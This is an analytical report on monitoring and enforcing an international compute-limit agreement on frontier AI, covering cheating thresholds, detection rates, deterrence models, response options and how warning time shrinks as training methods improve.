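Officials never fully said how much cheating would be significant. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to say how many hidden missiles would matter, replying instead that Russia had little military reason to cheat. The committee would have preferred them to specify which types and levels of cheating were significant, ideally before the intelligence agencies published their cheating scenarios.

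Parties to a compute agreement could judge whether missing chips are significant by how long a dangerous training run on them would take. About 8,000 missing H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, while 1,000 would need almost eight years. If the parties agreed in advance that any gap allowing a dangerous run within a year was significant, inspectors who found 10,000 chips missing would not have to debate whether it mattered. The threshold would have to fall as training methods improved. After one year of progress at the sixfold rate, about 1,300 chips would be enough to train an equally capable model in a year.

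Agreeing on the number beforehand would also partly answer an objection to the AI Futures Project's Plan A. A critic of the plan praises its inspections but points out that people have to interpret the results, such as by deciding whether a gap in the chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. In the plan's own account of how it might fail, the monitoring mostly works, but regulators defer to companies and leaders approve risks they have underestimated. The critic accepts that incentives can keep deliberate cheating from being worthwhile, but does not accept that they stop officials from explaining away awkward evidence.

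Suppose genuine findings at a hidden site arrive at an average rate of 0.1 a month. The chance that at least one leads to action by month 8 is 55 percent if officials act on every finding, but 33 percent if they wrongly dismiss half of them. The lower figure assumes that officials judge each finding independently. Officials who dismissed the first finding have a reason to dismiss the second, which would lower the chance further.

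The critic wants officials to commit publicly to telling the truth, owning their decisions and repairing the harm they cause. Such a commitment would be easy to make, but an official under pressure could break it as easily as they could ignore an alarm. A fixed threshold and a deadline would be harder to evade. For example, the agreement could require countermeasures to begin 30 days after inspectors report a significant gap, unless the accused party has let them resolve it. Officials could still argue about whether the gap was real, but delay would no longer help the violator.

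### Choosing a response

Nobody has ever enforced an agreement of this kind, so the times below are rough judgments.

| Response | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Weeks | The accused party can refuse or move the chips |
| Withdrawing permission to compute | When the current permission expires | Works only on chips built to require permission |
| Cutting off power | Hours, if the host government agrees | Useless if that government is the violator |
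| Cutting off new chips | Months | The violator may already have enough |
| Resuming one's own development | Weeks to months | Brings another country closer to the danger level |
| Cyber sabotage | Days, if prepared | The victim repairs the flaw that let the attacker in |
| Military attack | Days, if prepared | War, and the violator may rebuild |

If a company hides a site, the host government can order an inspection and then a power cut, which is probably enough. The options are much worse when that government is the violator. In the example, the government already has all 100,000 chips one month before the first alarm, so an export ban would deprive it of little except spare parts.

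Under Plan A, each country would put its newest computers where the other could reach them, so a country that broke the deal could lose far more computing power than it had hidden. This threat might deter a violation, but carrying it out wouldn't affect the hidden site.

Resuming development protects a country's position relative to the violator. In Gan's model, a leader stays ahead if it restarts before the follower catches up and then advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. But an agreement meant to keep every country below the danger level has then failed, because two projects are heading toward that level.

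Sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or disabling a site's cooling, could stop the violator without a second project. These methods work best the first time, because the victim then fixes the weakness and may disconnect its computers from outside networks. An attacker that used its best method on a minor violation might have no effective method left for a serious one.

Deciding to attack can take far longer than the attack. Israel and the United States held back for more than two years while Iran was within weeks of having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. They may have been waiting for signs that Iran intended to build a weapon, but a government that waited that long for proof of a violator's intentions would act only after a 12-month breakout was complete.

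### How much delay an attack could buy

Some strategists expect countries to attack each other's AI projects even without an agreement. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines this argument, made by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. They forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and will stop the rival with cyberattacks on data centers or strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. Most critics doubt governments would carry out the threat, given the risk of massive retaliation.

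A simulation of attacks on American and Chinese computing power estimated how long they would delay superintelligence. It set the effective compute needed for superintelligence, projected each country's stock of chips, and used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how fast that stock would produce better methods. It then removed part of the stock and measured how much later the country reached the target. It assumed that the attacked country would keep racing and pay whatever was needed to continue building at the planned pace.

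Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing AI chips caused little delay, because each year's new chips outnumber the last year's. Attacks on the chip factories of TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China caused almost ten times as much delay at best, but they worked well only if they came before the victim had installed most of the chips it would need. Attacking data centers and factories together stayed effective for longer. The most effective campaign destroyed 90 percent of existing chips and then 90 percent of all new ones every month.

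No attack in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The author suggests a rough overall range of one to five years for the delay. He or she expects even a limited campaign to involve several dozen targets on a nuclear power's territory.

The victim could recover much of the lost time by giving its remaining chips to its leading company. In the simulation, transferring 90 percent of them and using all of those for AI research almost canceled the effect of the combined attack on data centers and factories. After an attack on the factories alone, the leading company could end up with more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

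The simulation covers an open race between whole countries, so its delays don't carry over directly to a hidden project. A hidden project has fewer sites and can't openly buy replacements, which should make an attack more effective, provided the attacker knows where every site is. But once exposed, the violator no longer has to hide. Suppose an attack destroys the 100,000 chips in the example and the violator responds by seizing 200,000 from its declared data centers, about a tenth of the chips in China at the end of 2025. It could then complete the main run in about two weeks instead of 29 days. An attack on the hidden site would therefore achieve little unless governments could also stop the declared data centers.

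The time gained might also be hard to use. After an attack, the victim would probably move its project into protected military sites and stop cooperating with inspectors. The attacker would have another year or more before the project reached the danger level, but would know much less about when that would happen.

### How much monitoring deters a violation

Deterring violations may require less monitoring than stopping every one. Gan calculates how much monitoring deterrence requires by treating the decision to cheat as a gamble. During a pause, each of two countries can comply or secretly advance. If one cheats and the other finds out within the response window, w, the time in which a response would still work, the other restarts its own program and the two countries race. If the other doesn't find out in time, the violator gains a decisive advantage.

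Gan gives each outcome a value, based on a country's chance of surviving, its share of control over the future and its costs.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and nobody responds in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Cheating successfully is worth 0.7 more than complying, and getting caught is worth 1.5 less. A country that cares only about the average result will therefore comply if its chance of getting caught is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent.

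As with hidden sites, the chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the average number of findings a month. Deterrence then requires:

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

The quantity ξ measures the temptation to cheat, and would be zero if successful cheating were worth no more than complying. With a 12-month window, the detection rate m has to be at least 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take an average of 31 months to find a violation, and 68 percent of violators would succeed before anyone could respond.

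Limiting successful breakouts to 5 percent requires much more monitoring:

m ≥ ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 12 = 0.25 a month

This is almost eight times the rate that deterrence requires. The lower rate is enough to deter a government that weighs the gamble as Gan describes, but it gives poor protection against one that cheats anyway. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a country will cheat whatever the odds, the chance of a successful breakout is 6.8 percent at the lower rate and 0.5 percent at the higher one.

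The Joint Staff assured the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that Russia would gain little by secretly adding warheads to its missiles and so had little reason to try. The committee replied in 1992 that countries sometimes break treaties for reasons unrelated to rational military planning as Americans see it. Threatening a government may also fail to deter officials who are hiding a program from it. The committee worried that Russia's biological weapons program, perhaps still running, showed that the military could continue a violation against the wishes of civilian leaders.

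The time needed to respond to a violation shortens the window for detecting it. In the running example, a 12-month breakout and a four-month response leave eight months, so the detection rate needed for deterrence rises to 0.048 a month. The rate of 0.1 assumed for hidden sites is high enough, although 45 percent of violators would still go undetected until it was too late to respond. At the rate of 0.024 suggested by the record of chip smuggling, violators could expect to gain by cheating.

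Gan's threshold is probably too low for real governments. In the model, every finding is true and public, and officials never explain one away. The model also leaves out the possibility that a catastrophe happens before the finding, which would make a late finding less of a deterrent. A penalty beyond the race itself would lower the threshold. If a violator caught in time also lost computers worth 1.0 on Gan's scale, a 22 percent chance of getting caught would be enough to make it comply.

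### What monitoring the parties will pay for

Each country accepts monitoring only if it loses less from being monitored than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 and racing 1.0, so neither country will give up more than 1.5. Gan assumes that monitoring reduces a country's payoff by 27 for each unit of m, the number of findings a month, which limits m to 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056.

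| Standard, with a 12-month window | Findings a month | Chance of a timely finding | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to deter | 0.032 | 32 percent | 0.9 |
| Most that both will pay for | 0.056 | 49 percent | 1.5 |
| Rate assumed for hidden sites | 0.1 | 70 percent | 2.7 |
| At most 5 percent of breakouts succeed | 0.25 | 95 percent | 6.7 |

On these figures, both countries will pay for enough monitoring to deter a violation, but not enough to limit successful breakouts to 5 percent. The cost per unit would have to fall from 27 to about 6 for them to afford the 5 percent standard.

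A shorter window raises the rate needed for deterrence until it reaches the most that the parties will pay for. Dividing ξ by that maximum gives the critical window:

0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.9 months

If the time left to respond is shorter than the critical window, the countries could still build a system that deters cheating, but each would rather race than pay for it. In a 12-month breakout, the response delay can't exceed about five months. Halving the cost of monitoring would shorten the critical window to 3.4 months, while doubling it would lengthen the window to 13.8 months, longer than the breakout itself, and rule out an agreement from the start. Because the breakout time shrinks during a pause, an agreement that works at first may stop working later.

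The critical window also depends on the share of control each country expects from a race. Gan's example assumes equal shares. If the leader expected 60 percent, the follower would gain less from the agreement and have more reason to cheat, and the critical window would rise to 11.2 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up. No agreement would then work at the original monitoring cost, though one could at half that cost.

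Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost for illustration, and notes that no evidence guides the choice of two of the main values, those placed on survival and control. The figure of 6.9 months is therefore not an estimate for any real agreement. The relationships between the terms are more useful, particularly the result that a faster response reduces the monitoring the parties need.

### When a threat to respond is not credible

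A potential violator will also consider whether the other country would really restart its program. In Gan's example, once a violation is found, restarting is worth 1.0 to that country and continuing to wait is worth 0.6, so it would do better to restart. In general, restarting is worthwhile if the control the country would regain, discounted for the chance that nobody survives, is worth more than the added development costs and the added risk of catastrophe. In the example, the regained control is worth 1.2 after that discount, and the added costs and risk total 0.8.

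The threat to race doesn't deter violations if racing is dangerous enough. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent when one country advances and 40 percent when both do. If the chance when both advance were above 53 percent and nothing else changed, waiting would be better than racing. The potential violator could work this out too and would no longer fear detection.

The risks are far higher in the scenario behind Gan's model, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. No amount of monitoring deters cheating at first, because the other country would rather wait than respond by racing. Both countries continue safety research during the pause, which makes a later race less dangerous, and the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the first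 day.

The governments most worried about AI are therefore the least able to deter a violation by threatening to resume their own development. They would need to respond without starting a second dangerous project, for example by cutting off the violator's power or sabotaging its site. A nuclear-armed violator may doubt that they would risk such a response either.

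## Keeping the warning time as the agreement ages

A response that is fast enough in an agreement's first year may be too slow in its third. Researchers keep finding better methods and companies keep installing chips, so drift time and breakout time both shrink unless the parties change the rules.

### What a fixed limit loses each year

The running example starts with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a danger level of 10^26 FLOP. The table shows what happens if methods keep improving sixfold a year. The secret run uses 100,000 H100-equivalents throughout.

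| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the danger level (FLOP) | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Length of the secret run | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours | 3 hours |
| Drift time left under a fixed limit | 31 months | 19 months | 7 months | None |
| Limit that keeps a 100-fold gap (FLOP) | 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

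If the parties lower the limit sixfold every year, the gap stays at 100 and the drift time stays at 31 months. How fast the limit must fall depends on the pace of research. With threefold yearly improvement, a limit of 3.3 × 10^23 would be low enough after one year, but with 16-fold improvement it would have to be 6.3 × 10^22.

Lowering the limit does little to lengthen the breakout time, because a violator ignores the limit. The breakout time shrinks more slowly than the main training run, since research, post-training and converting a site take as long as before. It falls from 12 months to about 10 after one year and 9 after two, if the violator gathers the number of chips that makes the breakout fastest. With five months for detection and four for the response, the margin falls from 3 months to 1 and then to zero.

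### Why the limit can't keep falling

After 31 months on this schedule, the ban threshold would fall to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty starts monitoring. Every run that inspectors now approve would then be illegal. To keep supervising any training, inspectors would have to cover runs small enough for hobbyists.

Unmonitored hardware is a worse problem. MIRI's draft does not require monitoring for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 of these chips perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, and the compute needed to reach the danger level falls to that amount in about three years. After four and a half years, a single H100-equivalent could train a dangerous model in a year. Scher and colleagues accept that the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink as fast as the compute requirement, and that inspectors would eventually have to monitor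 consumer computers. They are unsure that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. They mention lowering the threshold from 16 chips to 8, which would add less than five months if the compute requirement falls sixfold each year.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects compute limits to become unworkable once one consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. Governments may not notice that point until they have passed it, because nobody can yet measure how close a model or a training method is to being dangerous. Barnett concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research as well.

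Lowering the limits also doesn't remove existing models. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining. A developer could therefore fine-tune a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP and stay within MIRI's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. To offset sixfold annual progress, that ceiling would also have to fall, reaching 10^22 FLOP after about 15 months.

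### Gan's agreement clock

A growing stock of chips can shorten the warning time even if nobody finds a better method. In Gan's model, two countries stop improving their AI for 36 months but keep building data centers, and their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability between them stays the same, but the later in the pause the follower starts to cheat, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to catch up.

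| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement is worth more to each country than an open race, which is valued at 1.0, until month 18.9. At that point the catch-up time drops below the critical window of 6.9 months, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

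An inspection standard that is strict enough when the agreement starts can therefore be too weak a year later. Suppose the parties promise to detect any violation within 12 months. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

Gan varies the assumptions to see which of them move the date.

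| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

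The original example assumes an instant response. With the four-month response delay used elsewhere in the running example, the catch-up time would have to be at least 10.9 months. By interpolation from Gan's figures, the agreement would stop holding in about month 4.

Unlike the other changes, which slow the follower down, safety research makes a catastrophe less likely while both countries comply, so each has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. If matching the leader's safety research cut the risk under the agreement by about a third, the critical window would shrink from 6.9 months to 5.4. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but there is still a benefit if this raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

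Gan calls each of these dates a boundary for its illustrative inputs, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. With the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With lower risks, it would stop holding almost at once, because the countries would gain less from it. The shrinking catch-up time is better supported than the dates because it follows from the growth in chips. In the model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if the parties froze their computing power during the pause. The model also assumes that neither country's AI improves while both comply, so leaked methods would make the catch-up time shrink faster than it does in the model.

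### The upkeep cycle

To keep a positive margin, the parties have to repeat their original calculation with new figures. A quarterly cycle would fit MIRI's draft, which has them update their chip registers at least every 90 days:

1. Test the strongest permitted models for the abilities that define the danger level.
2. Estimate how much less compute new models need to match old ones.
3. Recount the chips and compare the total with factory output.
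4. Recalculate the drift time and the breakout time.
5. Adjust the limits, the inspections or the supply of chips.

Suppose that six months into the running example, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP does as well as one that took 10^24 at the start. Methods have improved tenfold, so reaching the danger level probably now takes 10^25 FLOP. The drift time is 15 months if progress returns to sixfold a year, but only 6 months if it continues at the new pace. The parties had planned to start tightening the limit when 14 months were left, so they should act immediately. Lowering the limit to 10^23 FLOP would restore the 100-fold gap between the limit and the danger level. If the recount also finds 10,000 H100-equivalents missing, those chips could now complete the forbidden run in 29 days, compared with 289 at the start.

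Under MIRI's draft, the treaty's technical body could gather this evidence by asking for copies of any model trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, during and after training. By testing these models, it would learn whether the same amount of compute was producing more capable AI, and could propose lower limits if it was.

This gauge would measure legal progress better than secret progress. Monitored runs may use only methods on an approved list, and a government with a secret method has a strong incentive to keep it out of a run that its rival will inspect. Some methods also help large models more than small ones, so tests on models trained with 10^23 FLOP could understate what a violator would achieve with 10^26. A single discovery could also use up the drift time between two reviews. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2,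 which is more than a year of progress at the sixfold rate.

The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could lower a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. If China objected to the emergency limit of 10^23 in the example, the limit would return to 10^24 after 30 days, even though the evidence had not changed. The parties could reverse this default by writing into the agreement that the limit would fall every quarter unless both countries agreed to hold it. This schedule might prove too strict, but the parties could correct that more easily than they could recall a dangerous model.

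### Other ways to restore the margin

Lowering the limit is only one of the adjustments available, and it mainly protects the drift time.

| Measure | Effect on drift time | Effect on breakout time | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limits | Restores it | Very little | Bans useful models and eventually reaches small computers |
| Frozen or shrinking chip stock | Little, unless researchers run short of chips | Leaves fewer chips to divert | Less AI for everyone, and hidden chips remain |
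| Research ban | Slows its decline | Slows its decline | Hard to verify |
| Deleting strong models | Removes AI help with research | Removes a head start, once | One hidden copy defeats it |

Freezing the chip stock stops Gan's clock but doesn't offset better methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, 100,000 chips can do as much after a year as 600,000 could at the start, so the stock would have to shrink by five-sixths a year to compensate. Even a complete halt to production wouldn't shrink the stock that fast, because chips typically last a few years. MIRI's draft is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips, since a country could join the agreement, build up its own factories and then leave. Members would need the council's consensus to sell such equipment to each other. The draft also bans research into more efficient chips, because they would draw less power and be easier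 to hide.

If a research ban halved the pace of progress, the limit could fall to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP after two years instead of one, and unmonitored clusters of 16 chips would become dangerous after six years instead of three. But Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse monitoring. Governments would also have to convince each other that their military laboratories contained no secret AI program, which is difficult even for governments that don't have one.

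Deleting a strong model is a one-time gain, and Barnett describes verifying the deletion as an unsolved problem. The largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte. Training a frontier model creates many copies across many chips, as well as versions saved during training, and the developer could have taken a copy before inspectors arrived. A model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few. If it can automate AI research, inspectors would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training of such a model is much easier than containing it afterward.

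### Fewer chips or slower methods

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want to slow the discovery of better methods, but they disagree about chips and secrecy. MIRI would ban the research, keep training runs small and allow the council to cap chip production. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would let the stock of chips grow but limit how fast companies' methods improved, and it would make companies publish their research. It favors adding chips over improving methods because a covert project can copy a method but not a guarded data center.

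One of them estimates that a covert project could use about 38 percent of all progress in capabilities if companies published their research, and 7 percent if researchers worked in sealed facilities. Both estimates assume that half of the progress comes from training compute and that little of this half leaks. If more of the progress came from methods, publication would help a covert project more. The writers accept this leakage because publication lets outside experts and foreign regulators check what companies are doing.

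More compute would also let companies use safer but less efficient methods. For example, a company might choose a model that reasons in readable text over one whose reasoning people can't follow, and use a larger training run to make up for the lost ability.

Critics reply that the extra chips are "dry tinder", because if the agreement collapsed, every country could resume the race with far more computing power than it had before. Plan A treats this as a serious risk. One of its writers gives an agreement a 50 percent chance of collapsing or badly weakening within ten years, while another puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to, at about 20 percent. On those estimates, collapse or serious weakening is the more likely failure, and letting chips accumulate makes it worse.

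The proposed remedy is to build new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centers there against the other, but each could destroy its own before they were captured. Each would keep a smaller reserve of chips at home. The remedy depends on governments destroying some of their most valuable property during a crisis, when they might prefer to bargain or fight for it.

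A larger stock also makes the accounting harder. To rule out 100,000 hidden chips, inspectors must account for 99.5 percent of a world stock of 20 million, but 99.95 percent of a stock of 200 million. Plan A therefore depends even more than MIRI's proposal on training methods improving slowly. If they improved sixfold a year, 2,800 chips could complete the 29-day run after two years. The Plan A team's median estimate for a hidden Chinese project is 1.5 million chips.

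The main objection to MIRI's approach is that it relies on a research ban nobody knows how to enforce fully. The approach could also hold back safety research, because findings from weak models may not apply to stronger ones. The co-author who estimated the risk from covert projects thinks a uniform ten-year slowdown under harsh compute caps has a 50 percent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 95 percent for a well-executed Plan A and 20 percent for no slowdown. These are guesses by someone who helped write Plan A, but the odds are still much better with a crude cap than with none.

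For warning time alone, MIRI's approach looks safer, because a violator would have fewer chips to divert and fewer published methods to copy. The case for Plan A depends more on what people could learn and build during the slowdown.

### Starting before verification is ready

Governments may have to begin without most of the monitoring described so far. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force. If the compute needed to reach the danger level fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of almost 8,000 during a five-year delay.

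One proposal for an emergency agreement expects decisions to come in weeks, as in the Cuban missile crisis. After two to four weeks of preparation, the United States and China would make an interim deal lasting about three months. The deal would restrict the few data centers large enough to train an AI that can improve itself. Governments would check compliance with methods they already trust, such as spies, satellites and inspectors, and spend heavily on developing better ones. The proposal estimates that fewer than 100 people now work full-time on verifying limits on frontier AI, and expects that number to grow at least a hundredfold once a deal begins.

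Weak verification is easier to accept for three months than for three years. In the running example, a violator that starts from nothing doesn't have a working site until month 5.5, and one that has already hidden its chips and prepared a site needs 6.5 months to reach the danger level. Neither would reach it during the interim deal. But a violator could use those months to hide chips before anyone counted them, which would cut the breakout time under the later agreement from 12 months to 6.5.

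The parties would therefore gain a lot by counting chips early. MIRI's draft gives them 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared site, which is longer than the interim deal. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, in which monitoring would start within 10 days at data centers with more than 100,000 chips and in the next 30 at those with more than 10,000. This would quickly cover the sites where an open violation could progress fastest, but it would give the owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

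If negotiations over the permanent agreement stall, the interim deal could continue for years with verification designed for three months. Governments could guard against this by making each extension depend on a specific improvement, such as a completed chip register.

### What happens when the agreement ends

If an agreement has a fixed end date, companies that expect no renewal can prepare for that date by buying chips, building data centers and planning large training runs, all while obeying the limit. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the parties might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. A company with 1.5 million H100-equivalents ready when the limit expired could perform 10^26 FLOP in two days.

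Finke recommends a term of five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A late decision to terminate would give governments almost no notice. They could reduce this risk by deciding whether to renew at least a year before the term ended and by continuing to monitor chips after the training limit expired.

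A five-year term also requires slow research. If progress were sixfold a year, a run that took 29 days at the start of the term would take about five minutes on the same chips at the end. If a research ban cut the pace of progress by three-quarters, the same run would take three days at the end.

A country might also leave early. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with six months under the START nuclear treaty and two years under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far also took four months. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips to compete, and wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it.

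The governments that stay in the agreement would want more than four months' notice, because their response takes four months in the running example. If the departing country obeyed the limit until its notice ran out and had only the main run and post-training left, it would reach the danger level three months later. The others would then have seven months of warning, which leaves a margin of three months. They would have no margin if the departing country finished those steps during the notice period.

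Finke would prefer to raise the limit in steps as AI becomes safer to develop. Each step shortens the drift time unless the danger level has also risen. In the running example, a single tenfold increase would cut the drift time from 31 months to 15, just above the 14 months at which the parties should start tightening again.
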